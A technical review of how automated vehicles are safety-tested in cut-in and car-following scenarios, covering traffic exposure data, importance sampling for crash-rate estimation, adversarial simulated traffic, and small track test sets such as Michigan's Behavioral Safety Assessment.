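A distribution from one kind of traffic may not suit another. The highD recordings contain mainly fast traffic, so they were a poor match for the first version of UN Regulation No. 157, which covered speeds only up to 60 km/h. The AD4CHE recordings contain mainly slow traffic, so they are a poor match for higher speeds. On the two sections that Shi and colleagues used, the average speed was 33 km/h, although the speed limit was 120 km/h.

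The gap was closing in 43% of cut-ins in the Safety Pilot data, compared with about 17% in the normal distribution fitted to AD4CHE. The two datasets differ in country, congestion and detection rules, so this comparison cannot show how much each factor contributes. To isolate the effect of country, researchers would have to apply the same detection rule to traffic at similar speeds in both countries.

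Cut-ins can vary with speed even within one source. Among the closing cut-ins in the Safety Pilot data, Zhao and colleagues found that the average of 1/(time to collision) fell as speed rose, so cut-ins at higher speeds tended to leave more time before a collision. The speeds also formed two groups, one from local roads and one from motorways. Anyone testing a motorway system would need to exclude the local-road data before fitting a distribution.

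The traffic also affects which parameter seems most important. When Shi and colleagues simulated 1,000 cut-ins drawn from their distribution, the speed difference explained far more of the risk than the gap did. In congestion, almost all gaps are short, so they vary too little to explain much of the risk. In the faster highD traffic, de Gelder and Op den Camp treat the initial distance as a major influence on the outcome.

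### Cut-ins ahead of automated vehicles

Nearly all exposure data describe how people cut in ahead of other human drivers. People may leave less room ahead of an automated vehicle if they expect it to give way. Alhuraish and colleagues looked for this in 25,906 Waymo clips by comparing cut-ins ahead of the Waymo vehicle with cut-ins ahead of human drivers within 75 m of it.

| | Ahead of the Waymo vehicle | Ahead of a human driver |
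|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the vehicle cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the vehicle behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The typical gap ahead of the Waymo vehicle was 2 m shorter, although the shortest gaps were less common. The difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cases where the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

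By their definition, the larger speed difference means that the vehicle cutting in was pulling away faster, although they interpret it as drivers closing in on the automated vehicle faster. The gap was not closing in 91.4% of the 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo vehicle. A driver who is pulling away needs less room, which could explain much of the shorter gap. In the 61 cut-ins where the gap was closing, the times to collision did not differ significantly from those ahead of human drivers.

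The automated vehicle's own driving may also contribute. Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that it keeps a longer following distance, which may create the space that other drivers move into. The distances are also inconsistent, because the median of the smallest distance during the lane change (12.1 m) is larger than the median gap at entry. The smallest distance should never exceed the gap at entry. The difference is about a car's length, so the two distances may be measured from different points on the vehicles.

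The study gives some evidence that automated vehicles meet a different mix of cut-ins than human drivers do, but not that the mix is more dangerous. Gaps of 5 to 10 m made up 58.9% of cut-ins ahead of the Waymo vehicle and 37.4% of those ahead of human drivers, so a tester who relies on data from human drivers could still underestimate how often automated vehicles meet such gaps.

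## Sampling cases to estimate a crash rate

The simplest way to estimate how often an automated vehicle would crash in cut-ins is to draw cut-ins at random from the exposure distribution, simulate each one and count the crashes. Because crashes are rare, this takes very many simulations. Importance sampling needs far fewer because the tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur in traffic, then corrects for this when calculating the crash rate.

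### The cost of random sampling

Suppose one cut-in in a million ends in a crash, so the crash probability *p* is 0.000001. A tester who simulates *n* random cut-ins and sees *m* crashes estimates *p* as *m*/*n*. To find how many simulations give an estimate within 20% of *p* at 95% confidence:

1. The standard deviation of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).
2. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to either side.
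3. That distance may be at most 0.2*p*, so 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) ≤ 0.2*p*.
4. Squaring both sides and solving for *n* gives *n* ≥ (1.96/0.2)² × (1 − *p*)/*p* = 96.04 × 999,999, or about 96 million.

The tester can expect about 96 crashes in those 96 million cut-ins. For rare events, the number of crashes needed depends only on the desired precision, so a vehicle that is ten times as safe takes ten times as many simulations. Halving the margin of error from 20% to 10% takes four times as many simulations. At 80% confidence, which the early studies used, 1.28 replaces 1.96, and about 41 crashes are enough for a 20% margin.

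If each simulation covers 10 s of driving, 96 million of them add up to 30 years. A large computer cluster can run that many, but the tester may have to repeat the work after every software update.

Showing that the crash rate is below a limit can take fewer simulations than measuring the rate. If 3 million random cut-ins produce no crash, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. But a vehicle will probably pass this check only if its true rate is well below the limit.

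### How importance sampling works

Let *f*(*x*) be the exposure of case *x*, meaning its share of all cut-ins in traffic. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the vehicle crashes in that case and 0 if it does not. The crash probability is the total exposure of the cases that end in a crash:

*p* = Σ *f*(*x*) *I*(*x*)

The tester now chooses another distribution, *q*, that favours dangerous cases. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

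*p* = Σ *q*(*x*) × [*f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *I*(*x*)

This is the average value of [*f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *I*(*x*) when the cases come from *q*. The tester can therefore draw *n* cases from *q*, simulate them, and estimate *p* as

(1/*n*) × Σ [*f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)/*q*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)] × *I*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)

The ratio *f*/*q* is the weight of a case. If a case comes up 1,000 times as often under *q* as in traffic, each crash in that case counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q* is above zero for every case that occurs in traffic and can end in a crash.

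The best *q* would draw only cases that end in a crash, in proportion to their exposure. Every weight would then equal *p*, so a single test would give *p* exactly. As Zhao and colleagues point out, nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing *p*, but a practical *q* should resemble it.

### A worked example

Suppose cut-ins fall into three groups. Cut-ins in the same group still differ in details, such as the exact gap, that determine whether a crash happens, so each group has a crash probability between 0 and 1.

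| Group | Cut-ins per million | Chance of a crash | Crashes per million cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap | 999,989 | 0 | 0 |
| Short gap | 10 | 6% | 0.6 |
| Short gap and the other car brakes | 1 | 40% | 0.4 |

The true crash rate is 1 per million cut-ins. A tester who does not know this runs 1,000 tests, with 20% from the first group and 40% from each of the other two. The table shows the expected result.

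| Group | Tests | Crashes | Weight of each crash | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gap | 200 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Short gap | 400 | 24 | 0.000025 | 0.0006 |
| Short gap and the other car brakes | 400 | 160 | 0.0000025 | 0.0004 |

The vehicle crashes in 184 of the 1,000 tests, but the weights of those crashes add up to 0.001. Dividing that sum by the 1,000 tests gives the correct rate of 1 per million. With this *q*, estimating the rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 1,440 tests instead of 96 million.

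The tester can also reuse the test results if the exposure changes. If short gaps without braking are twice as common in another country, their weight doubles and the estimate rises to 1.6 per million.

### How a bad choice of *q* misleads

Suppose the tester believes that nearly all the danger comes from cars that brake while cutting in, and so draws 80% of the tests from that group, 0.01% from the short-gap group, and the rest from ordinary cut-ins.

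In 1,000 tests, the vehicle crashes about 320 times, all in the braking group. Each crash has a weight of 0.00000125, so the estimate is 0.4 per million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.44. The true rate is 2.5 times the estimate. A run of 1,000 tests has a 99.4% chance of including no crash from the short-gap group, and therefore of underestimating the rate in this way.

The wrong estimate looks more precise than the right one. After 1,000 tests, its margin of error appears to be 9%, compared with 24% for the estimate from the good *q*. A tester who stops when the margin falls to 20% would accept the wrong estimate after about 200 tests.

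A short-gap crash occurs about once in 167,000 tests, with a weight of 0.1. If the first one occurs in test 100,000, the estimate jumps from 0.4 to 1.4 per million. The estimate would be correct if averaged over endless repeated runs, but almost any single run of practical length gives a rate that is too low. A reliable estimate with this *q* would take nearly 6 million tests.

The calculated margin of error cannot reveal the problem because it reflects only the crashes that have occurred. Testers can check for the problem by repeating the estimate with a different *q* and by running extra tests in cases they expect to be safe.

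### The founding studies

Researchers at the University of Michigan introduced importance sampling to this field in the mid-2010s. They used the Safety Pilot recordings to model human drivers and simulated a simple automated vehicle driving among them.

In the lane-change study, Zhao and colleagues simulated a vehicle with adaptive cruise control and an emergency braking system modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo V60. They searched for a good *q* in rounds, each time simulating several hundred lane changes, finding the crashes, and adjusting *q* to make similar cases more likely. The best *q* for counting crashes mainly favoured short times to collision, which trigger the emergency braking, while the best *q* for counting conflicts, in which the vehicle merely came too close to the other one, mainly favoured short gaps.

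Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) extended the method to car-following in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*. They extracted 163,332 periods of car-following longer than 50 s from 1.3 million miles of driving data. Car-following is harder to sample because the lead vehicle can change its acceleration at every time step, whereas the simulated lane change depends only on its starting conditions. They calculated the most probable sequence of accelerations that would lead to a crash at a given moment, shifted the lead vehicle's behaviour towards it, and varied that moment from run to run.

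The table compares the number of simulations with and without importance sampling. It includes the later cut-in study by Huang and colleagues. All figures are for a 20% margin at 80% confidence.

| Scenario and event | Random sampling | Importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-following, crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 times |
| Car-following, injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 times |
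| Car-following, conflict | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 times |
| Lane change, conflict | 5,900 | 364 | 16 times |
| Cut-in, crash (Huang and colleagues) | 55 million | 7,840 | 7,000 times |

Sampling from a good *q* saves the most tests for the rarest events. Random sampling needs more tests as an event becomes rarer, but the number needed with a good *q* hardly changes.

Zhao and colleagues report much larger reductions for lane changes, by factors of about 2,000 to 20,000, because they compare miles driven instead of numbers of simulations. For conflicts, they compare 45,300 miles of ordinary driving with 16.4 simulated miles. Importance sampling accounts for a factor of only 16. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from skipping the uneventful driving between lane changes, as any scenario-based simulation does.

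The car-following study also includes an unsuccessful *q*. As a baseline, Zhao and colleagues drew each change in the lead vehicle's acceleration from a wide uniform distribution. These random changes largely cancelled out, so the lead vehicle remained easy to follow, and the crash estimate had still not settled after a million simulations. The unsettled estimate made this failure visible, unlike the one in the worked example.

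In a typical crash sampled with the better *q*, the lead vehicle sped up, the automated vehicle accelerated to catch up, and the lead vehicle then braked hard. Zhao and colleagues note that the Euro NCAP and ISO tests of the time did not include this sequence.

### When the exposure distribution is wrong

Importance sampling reduces the error from running too few tests, but it does not correct errors in *f*, the exposure distribution. For example, more simulations would not have closed the 40-fold gap between the two fits of the highD cut-ins.

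Xu, Zou and Sun observed this problem in *Accelerated testing for automated vehicles safety evaluation in cut-in scenarios* (2018). They fitted distributions to 32,104 cut-ins recorded in Shanghai and simulated a vehicle much like the one in the lane-change study. With their choice of *q*, they needed 286 tests to estimate the conflict rate, while random sampling needed 10,391. However, both random and importance sampling from the fitted distributions converged to a conflict rate that differed from the one based on the recorded data.

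They then added a correction based on the difference between the fitted and recorded averages, which they report made the result 23% more accurate. To calibrate it, they needed to know the conflict rate in some of the recorded data. This is possible for conflicts, which their test counts suggest occur in about 0.4% of cut-ins. But at a crash rate of one in a million, 32,104 recordings would be expected to contain only 0.03 crashes, too few for calibration.

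### A library of important cases

Feng and colleagues choose *q* by giving each case a score equal to its exposure times its difficulty. Difficulty is the probability that a surrogate driver model crashes in that case. The surrogate is a simple formula that stands in for the vehicle under test, whose software the tester usually cannot inspect.

A type of cut-in that accounts for one in every 1,000 cut-ins and makes the surrogate crash 1% of the time scores 0.00001. A type that accounts for only one in 10 million but always makes the surrogate crash scores 0.0000001, a hundredth as much. If the surrogate always crashed in the same cases as the vehicle under test, the ideal *q* would sample cases in proportion to this score.

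Feng and colleagues kept the combinations of gap and speed difference that scored above 1/3,420, which gave a library of 342 cases out of 3,420, or 10%. They drew 90% of their tests from the library in proportion to the scores and spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining cases, so that every case had some chance of being tested.

Estimating the crash rate to within 20% took 2,090 tests with the library and 190,000 with random sampling. Any gap under 1 m counted as a crash. Judging from the number of random tests, such gaps occurred in roughly one in 2,000 to one in 5,000 cut-ins, depending on the confidence level, which makes them much more common than the crashes in the Michigan studies.

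### Adapting the library to the vehicle

If the vehicle under test differs from the surrogate, the library wastes tests on some cases that the vehicle handles easily and leaves out others in which it crashes. The missing cases cause the same problem as the bad *q* in the worked example, because the tester rarely draws them and each crash in them has a large weight.

Feng and colleagues correct the library during testing:

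1. Run 50 tests, about half from the library and half from outside it.
2. Compare each result with the surrogate's predicted result.
3. Estimate the difference for untested cases with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that assumes similar cases have similar results and also calculates how uncertain each estimate is.
4. Correct the surrogate's predictions, rebuild the library, and run the test that should improve the crash estimate most.
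5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 50 tests, then estimate the crash rate with the final library.

A slightly smaller gap can make a vehicle crash when it would otherwise have avoided a collision. Ordinary regression would smooth over this abrupt change, so step 3 first estimates how likely the vehicle and surrogate are to differ in each case, and then by how much.

After these 100 tests, estimating the crash rate took an average of 21 more tests over 100 repetitions. The total of 121 was about a seventeenth of the number needed with the original library.

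The final 21 tests are convincing only if the first 100 have found all the important differences. About two of the 21 come from the roughly 3,000 cases outside the library. If the corrected library still omits a dangerous case, those two tests are very unlikely to find it. The simulated vehicle also had only two quantities to respond to. With more parameters, 100 tests would cover far less of the range, a problem Feng and colleagues acknowledge they have not solved.

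### Adversarial traffic

In continuous traffic, each surrounding vehicle makes a new decision every second or so, and the weight of a test is the product of the weights of all the altered decisions. The total weight can therefore vary enormously between tests. If each decision increases the average squared weight by 10%, five decisions multiply it by about 1.6, but 100 decisions multiply it by almost 14,000, and a few tests then dominate the estimate.

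*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) reduces the number of altered decisions. The surrounding vehicles normally choose manoeuvres with the same probabilities as drivers in the Michigan motorway recordings. At each time step, the program scores every possible manoeuvre by multiplying its exposure by the chance that it leads to a crash with a surrogate vehicle. If any manoeuvre scores above zero, the program selects the surrounding vehicle with the highest total score and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The others continue to drive normally.

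The program altered only about 1.5% of the manoeuvres near the vehicle under test. This made one of the two simulated vehicles crash in 4.6% of its 400 m test drives, compared with about one drive in 6 million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the rates of all five types of collision, including rear-end crashes and sideswipes, matched those in ordinary simulated traffic within the margin of error.

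| Simulated vehicle | Random sampling | Adversarial traffic | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on standard traffic models | 43.9 million drives | 87,400 drives | 513,000 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 141 million drives | 23,200 drives | 1.54 million |

These counts are for a margin of 30% and vary between runs. In a separate comparison, the second vehicle needed an average of 2,270 to 9,400 drives, depending on how often the selected vehicle kept to normal behaviour. The saving is large in every case.

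The simulation included only motorway traffic in dry, daylight conditions. Every lane change took one second, and the surrounding vehicles chose their manoeuvres independently of one another. The simulation did not test whether the automated vehicle's sensors would detect the surrounding vehicles.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used AI to train the surrounding vehicles. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the outcomes, works poorly in ordinary traffic because almost nothing that happens affects whether a crash occurs. The team therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and kept the dangerous ones. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, gives the example of another driver running a red light.

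The trained traffic made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The team also used it with a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, where the car responded to virtual vehicles.

To estimate a crash rate using traffic trained to cause crashes, the tester has to record how likely the trained vehicle was to choose each manoeuvre and know how likely a human driver would have been to choose it. Without both probabilities, the tests can still reveal faults, but the tester cannot calculate the weights needed for the estimate.

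### Quantile-based and volume-based methods

Subset simulation is a quantile-based method that doesn't require the tester to choose *q* in advance. The tester simulates 1,000 random cut-ins, ranks them by how close the vehicle came to a crash, and keeps the worst 10%. The tester then makes small random changes to these cases, accepting or rejecting each change to preserve the cases' relative exposure. This produces a new set of 1,000 cases at least as dangerous as the 10% cut-off, and the tester keeps the worst 10% again.

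Each round reduces the probability by a factor of ten, so six rounds reach an event with a probability of one in a million after about 6,000 simulations. But the later cases all descend from a few earlier ones and tend to resemble each other, so the estimate is less certain than it would be if the cases were independent. The method can also miss a type of crash if cases similar to it look harmless in the early rounds.

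The volume-based method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025 measures the proportion of all possible cases in which the vehicle gets into danger, for example because the time to collision falls to 1 s or less. It counts every case equally instead of weighting cases by exposure, so the tester does not need traffic data, and dangerous cases are no longer rare in the sample.

The result depends on which cases the tester considers possible. If two vehicles can have speeds between 0 and 40 m/s and a gap of up to 100 m, the time to collision is already 1 s or less at the start in 6.7% of all combinations. Allowing gaps of up to 200 m lowers the proportion to 3.3%, although the vehicles are no safer. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn against comparing the proportion with a crash rate.

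They intend it for ranking vehicles tested over the same range of cases, and argue that for highly automated vehicles the ranking will nearly match one based on crash rates. Their argument assumes that the cases only one of two vehicles fails are about equally common in traffic, or that one vehicle is clearly better, which may not be true. Suppose vehicle A alone fails 1% of cases and vehicle B alone fails 2%. If the cases only A fails are on average ten times as common in traffic as those only B fails, they lead to five times as many dangerous events, yet A ranks higher. The method is therefore most useful for comparing vehicles when exposure data are missing.

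### From crashes per encounter to crashes per mile

A cut-in simulation gives the probability of a crash per cut-in. To convert this into a rate per mile, the tester multiplies it by the number of cut-ins per mile:

crashes per mile = cut-ins per mile × crash probability per cut-in

Zhao and colleagues counted about 173,600 cut-ins with a closing gap in 1,325,964 miles, or one every 7.64 miles. If one in a million of these ends in a crash, the vehicle has one such crash every 7.64 million miles.

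The number of miles is uncertain. Huang and colleagues report almost the same number of cut-ins over more than 2 million miles, or at least 11.5 miles per cut-in. The table shows how both figures affect the result. The crash probability for the lane-change study is estimated from the 47.1 million miles that random sampling would have needed, in which about 41 crashes would occur.

| Crash probability per million closing cut-ins | Miles per crash at one cut-in per 7.64 miles | Miles per crash at one cut-in per 11.5 miles |
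|---|---|---|
| 1 (example) | 7.6 million | 11.5 million |
| 0.74 (Huang and colleagues) | 10.3 million | 15.5 million |
| 6.7 (Zhao and colleagues) | 1.1 million | 1.7 million |

The two studies' crash probabilities differ by a factor of nine, although both use the same recordings and simulate a vehicle with adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. Differences in the vehicle's settings, the range of speeds and the fitted distributions could all contribute.

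Human crash rates provide a rough check on the simulated rate. US vehicles travelled 2.99 trillion miles in 2013, and Wang's estimate of 503,000 lane-change and merge crashes a year corresponds to one every 5.9 million miles. Zhao and colleagues' simulated vehicle would crash in cut-ins about three to five times as often. The vehicle may have been worse than a human driver, but the simulation also counts light contacts that drivers would never report to the police, and the fitted distribution may contain too many extreme cut-ins.

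A cut-in crash rate per mile covers only one type of crash. To get the rate for all driving, the tester has to repeat the calculation for every other type of encounter and add the results, without counting any crash twice. If one in a million cut-ins leads to a crash and the vehicle meets one cut-in every 7.64 miles, cut-ins cause 0.13 crashes per million miles. If the vehicle has one crash of any kind per million miles, halving its crash probability in cut-ins reduces the total by only about 7%.

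Car-following is harder to convert because it has no natural unit. Ten minutes behind the same car could count as one encounter or as ten, so the tester has to state a rate per hour or per mile of following. Feng and colleagues avoid this by simulating continuous traffic over a fixed distance. One crash in about 2.06 million drives of 400 m is one every 513,000 miles, close to the 479,000 miles they cite for human drivers on US highways. But this rate applies only to the motorway conditions they simulated, so a vehicle that also drives in cities or at night needs separate estimates for those.

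## Choosing a small test set that still represents traffic

A track programme can run only tens of cut-ins. Estimating a crash rate usually takes hundreds or thousands of tests, even with importance sampling, so it is better done in simulation. Track testers have to pick a few cases to stand for all the others, and the right choice depends on what they want the set to represent.

### What "representative" can mean

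A test set can serve three aims, which conflict when it has only a few cases. It can match traffic frequencies, so that common cut-ins make up most of the set. It can cover the parameter space, so that every combination of gap and speed is close to a tested one. Or it can span the levels of difficulty, from cut-ins that need gentle braking to those that need almost all the available grip.

An example test set of ten cut-ins combines five evenly spaced gaps up to 50 m with two evenly spaced closing speeds up to 10 m/s. The table gives the required deceleration in each case if the ego vehicle brakes at once.

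| Gap | Closing at 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) | Closing at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.63 m/s² | 5.63 m/s² |
| 15 m | 0.21 m/s² | 1.88 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0.13 m/s² | 1.13 m/s² |
| 35 m | 0.09 m/s² | 0.80 m/s² |
| 45 m | 0.07 m/s² | 0.63 m/s² |

The set covers the space evenly but does not cover the range of difficulty well. Nine cases require braking of less than 2 m/s², and one requires 5.6 m/s². A vehicle that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² would therefore pass nine cases and fail one, as would a vehicle that can brake at 5 m/s². The set also does not match traffic, since the gap closes in all ten cases but was closing in only 43% of cut-ins in the Safety Pilot recordings from Michigan.

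The next table compares these ten cases with two other sets of ten. Liu and colleagues based the bands on how hard human drivers braked in recorded cut-ins. About 20% of drivers braked at less than 0.27 m/s², 70% fell in the second band, 9% in the third and 1% in the hardest.

| Deceleration | Even coverage (the ten cases above) | Traffic frequencies | Levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.27 m/s² | 4 | 2 | 0 |
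| 0.27–1.96 m/s² | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 1.96–4.41 m/s² | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 4.41–7.06 m/s² | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Ten cut-ins drawn at random from traffic have a 90% chance of including none from the hardest band. The set in the last column avoids this, but seven of its ten cases fall within about an eighth of the range of gaps and speeds.

### A score for resemblance to traffic

De Gelder and colleagues compared generated scenarios with recorded ones using a score based on the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one set of events into another. If the generated gaps are 10, 20 and 30 m and the recorded gaps are 12, 20 and 37 m, the distance is (2 + 0 + 7)/3 = 3 m. For whole scenarios, the calculation combines all the parameters on a common scale.

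Let *F* be the recordings used to fit the model, *H* the recordings held back for checking, *G* the generated scenarios, and *D* the distance between two sets. The score is

*D*(*H*, *G*) + β × [*D*(*H*, *G*) − *D*(*F*, *G*)]

with β = 0.25, and lower is better. The first term rewards scenarios that resemble recordings the model has never seen. The term in brackets is the penalty for copying the fitted recordings.

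For a braking lead vehicle, resampling the recorded events matched the held-back events about as closely as the best model did. But the penalty for copying raised its score to 0.97, worse than the model's 0.84.

The score is an average over all events, so rare dangerous ones hardly affect it. If one recorded cut-in in 1,000 has a gap of 5 m and the model generates a gap of 20 m instead, the average distance grows by only 0.015 m. A test set of hard cases would also score badly, even if it was useful. The score is therefore better for evaluating the model that generates scenarios than the few cases a tester picks from it.

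### Grids and bands of difficulty

A regular grid, like the ten cut-ins above, is easy to explain and repeat, and anyone can see which values it skips. But it can miss a weakness that lies between grid points. A vehicle that fails only at gaps between 7 and 13 m would pass every case at 5 m and 15 m.

Stratified sampling lets the tester directly control how many cases of each difficulty the test set contains. The tester calculates the required deceleration for every combination of gap and speed, groups the combinations into bands by that deceleration, and draws a set number of cases from each band. To estimate how often the vehicle would fail in traffic, the tester multiplies the failure rate in each band by that band's share of traffic and adds the results.

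Suppose a vehicle is tested on ten cases from each of the three harder bands and fails only two, both from the hardest band. It has failed 6.7% of the tests, but if the hardest band accounts for 1% of cut-ins, the estimated failure rate in traffic is 20% of 1%, or 0.2%.

The bands are only as accurate as the measure of difficulty used to set them. Required deceleration does not reflect whether the other car is hard to see, for example because it is dark or a truck partly hides the car.

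### The few-shot method

The few-shot method of Li and colleagues aims to estimate a crash rate from 5 to 20 cut-ins. It relies on neighbourhoods:

1. Assign every possible cut-in to the test case it most resembles in gap and speed difference.
2. Weight each test case by how often the cut-ins assigned to it occur in traffic.
3. Add up the weights of the test cases in which the vehicle crashes.

If three test cases represent 99%, 0.9% and 0.1% of cut-ins and the vehicle crashes only in the last, the estimated crash rate is 0.1%.

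To choose the cases, Li and colleagues start with a random set and adjust it step by step to reduce the largest error across four surrogate driver models, which range from cautious to aggressive. They also penalise a test case if similar cut-ins have different outcomes. The search places most cases where some surrogates crash and others don't, and only a few among the easy cut-ins.

The method was compared with random sampling from traffic and with even coverage of the parameter space, and each was repeated 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

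| Method | 5 tests | 10 tests | 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from traffic | 1.07 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Even coverage | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Few-shot | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Li and colleagues give the vehicle's true crash rate as 0.03%, but their errors for random sampling are consistent with a rate of 0.3%. With five tests per repetition, the estimated crash rate is 0% if there is no crash and 20% if there is one. An average error of 1.07 percentage points matches a true rate of 0.3% if four repetitions had a crash. With a true rate of 0.03%, no whole number of repetitions with a crash would produce that error.

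If the rate is 0.3%, the few-shot estimate is off by an average of 37% with five tests and 28% with 20. These are small errors for so few tests. Quadrupling the number of tests reduces the error only a little, probably because much of what remains comes from differences between the surrogates and the vehicle. The vehicle in this trial was a version of the same driver model as the surrogates, so the error for a real automated vehicle could be much larger.

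### Deliberately critical cases

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, look for the hardest cases that a vehicle could still handle, given its measured braking and acceleration. Any collision then counts against the driving software, because a safe response existed. They don't consider traffic frequencies or coverage when choosing these cases.

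They applied this to merging, crossing, changing lanes and traffic lights, but the same reasoning works for cut-ins. Suppose the closing speed is 30 km/h and the automated vehicle starts braking after 0.75 s. To avoid a collision, it needs a gap of 11.2 m if it can brake at 7 m/s², or 13.2 m if it can brake at only 5 m/s². A cut-in at 12 m is difficult but avoidable for the first vehicle and unavoidable for the second, so testers cannot use one fixed set of critical cases for both.

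All four autopilots had safety problems in these tests. The results differed considerably from those of the Carla Leaderboard, a simulated benchmark whose scores do not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. However, testers cannot calculate a crash rate from a set of critical cases alone, because the set does not include how often each case occurs.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) examined eight open autopilots and found that most could pass a hard case and still fail an easier one. Testing only the hardest cases, though efficient, could therefore miss failures in easier ones. Neighbourhood methods have the same problem because they also infer the results of untested cases from tested ones.

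### The Michigan assessment

The University of Michigan's two-part *Behavioral Safety Assessment* of October 2026 combines several of these ideas. Its Behavioral Competency Test uses a small set of cases for each of 14 driving skills, including car-following and responding to a cut-in. Its Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate in simulated traffic. Liu and colleagues used both to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, on simulated city streets.

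They built the cut-in cases in four steps:

1. **Model:** Each case has just a gap and a speed difference. The testers cannot set the ego vehicle's speed, so they use the 8.3 m/s (30 km/h) that it chooses on an empty road.
2. **Calibrate:** The Argoverse 2 cut-ins show which combinations occur in traffic and how hard human drivers brake.
3. **Grade:** The required deceleration determines the risk level of each combination.
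4. **Select:** The test set includes only low-, medium- and high-risk cases, with the high-risk ones packed most densely.

| Risk level | Required deceleration | Place in the range of human braking |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 0.27 m/s² | Gentlest 20% |
| Low | 0.27–1.96 m/s² | Next 70% |
| Medium | 1.96–4.41 m/s² | Next 9% |
| High | 4.41–7.06 m/s² | Hardest 1% |
| Infeasible | Over 7.06 m/s² | Beyond the assumed limit of grip |

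The selection assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will also pass similar ones. A harder case represents a smaller neighbourhood of similar cases, so hard regions need more test cases. Liu and colleagues aimed for 95% confidence that the vehicle has the skill. But they set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed cut-in to zero, so the 95% figure depends on an assumption that the tests do not check.

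The procedure produced 36 cut-in cases. Autoware.Universe drove each one three times and had no collisions in the 108 runs. A single collision would have failed it on the whole skill.

This pass gives little evidence about how the system handles cut-ins that require hard braking. The system braked at 1.65 to 2.07 m/s² in every run, however hard the case was supposed to be. At least 70 runs had a medium or high risk label, which implies a required deceleration of about 2 m/s² or more. Yet when Liu and colleagues calculated the required deceleration from the runs themselves, it exceeded 2 m/s² in only two. In one of those it was 4.88 m/s², but the system avoided a collision by braking at about 2 m/s², so that figure must overstate what was needed.

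The system also started braking within 0.1 s in every run. The testers gave the software the exact positions of other vehicles, so it did not have to detect them with sensors. A real vehicle would probably react later.

The car-following tests had a similar weakness. In all 40 cases, the lead vehicle pulled away from rest, cruised and then braked to a stop at up to 7 m/s². The system passed them all, but it kept a median headway of 8.5 s while cruising, about six times the 1.4 s average for human drivers on motorways. This gap made even the hardest braking easy to handle, and the same 40 cases would have been much harder for a system that followed more closely.

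Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14 skills. An earlier version of the study, which Liu and colleagues released in May 2025, also reported 6 passes, though the six skills were not all the same. The table shows the skills whose results changed between the versions, along with car-following and the two worst results.

| Skill | 2025: cases failed | 2026: runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a cut-in | 14 of 46 | 0 of 108 |
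| Follow a lead vehicle | 0 of 40 | 0 of 120 |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting in from the next lane | 7 of 46 | 0 of 108 |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 0 of 53 | 7 of 273 |
| Merge into a roundabout | 0 of 40 | 8 of 120 |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle in the lane | 51 of 51 | 109 of 153 |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 26 of 33 | 78 of 99 |

The method for choosing cases changed between the two versions. In 2025 the team divided each risk level into equal cells and tested the centre of each cell. Changes in the software or its settings may also have affected the results, so the table does not show that the system became better at handling cut-ins. The total stayed at 6 out of 14 even though the results for four individual skills reversed, so an unchanged total does not mean that the individual results are unchanged.

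The Driving Intelligence Test gave about one crash per 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. The crashes included rear-end collisions and sideswipes. The 2025 version reports the same rate from the same number of laps, so the figure probably comes from the earlier trial, in which the system still failed the cut-in test.

### How a fixed set goes wrong

Developers can tune their systems to a published test. Peng (2019), in *Mcity ABC Test*, warns that if developers know the exact speeds and decelerations, a pass may indicate very little about how the vehicle behaves at other values. Peng proposes drawing the cases at random but keeping the difficulty equal for every vehicle. In the example of 30 cut-ins, each case is worth points according to its difficulty, and every vehicle gets the same number of five-point cases, four-point cases and so on.

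Random cases make it harder to compare two vehicles, because cases with the same points value may not be equally hard for both. A tester could combine a published set, which other laboratories can repeat, with a second set that stays secret until the day of the test.

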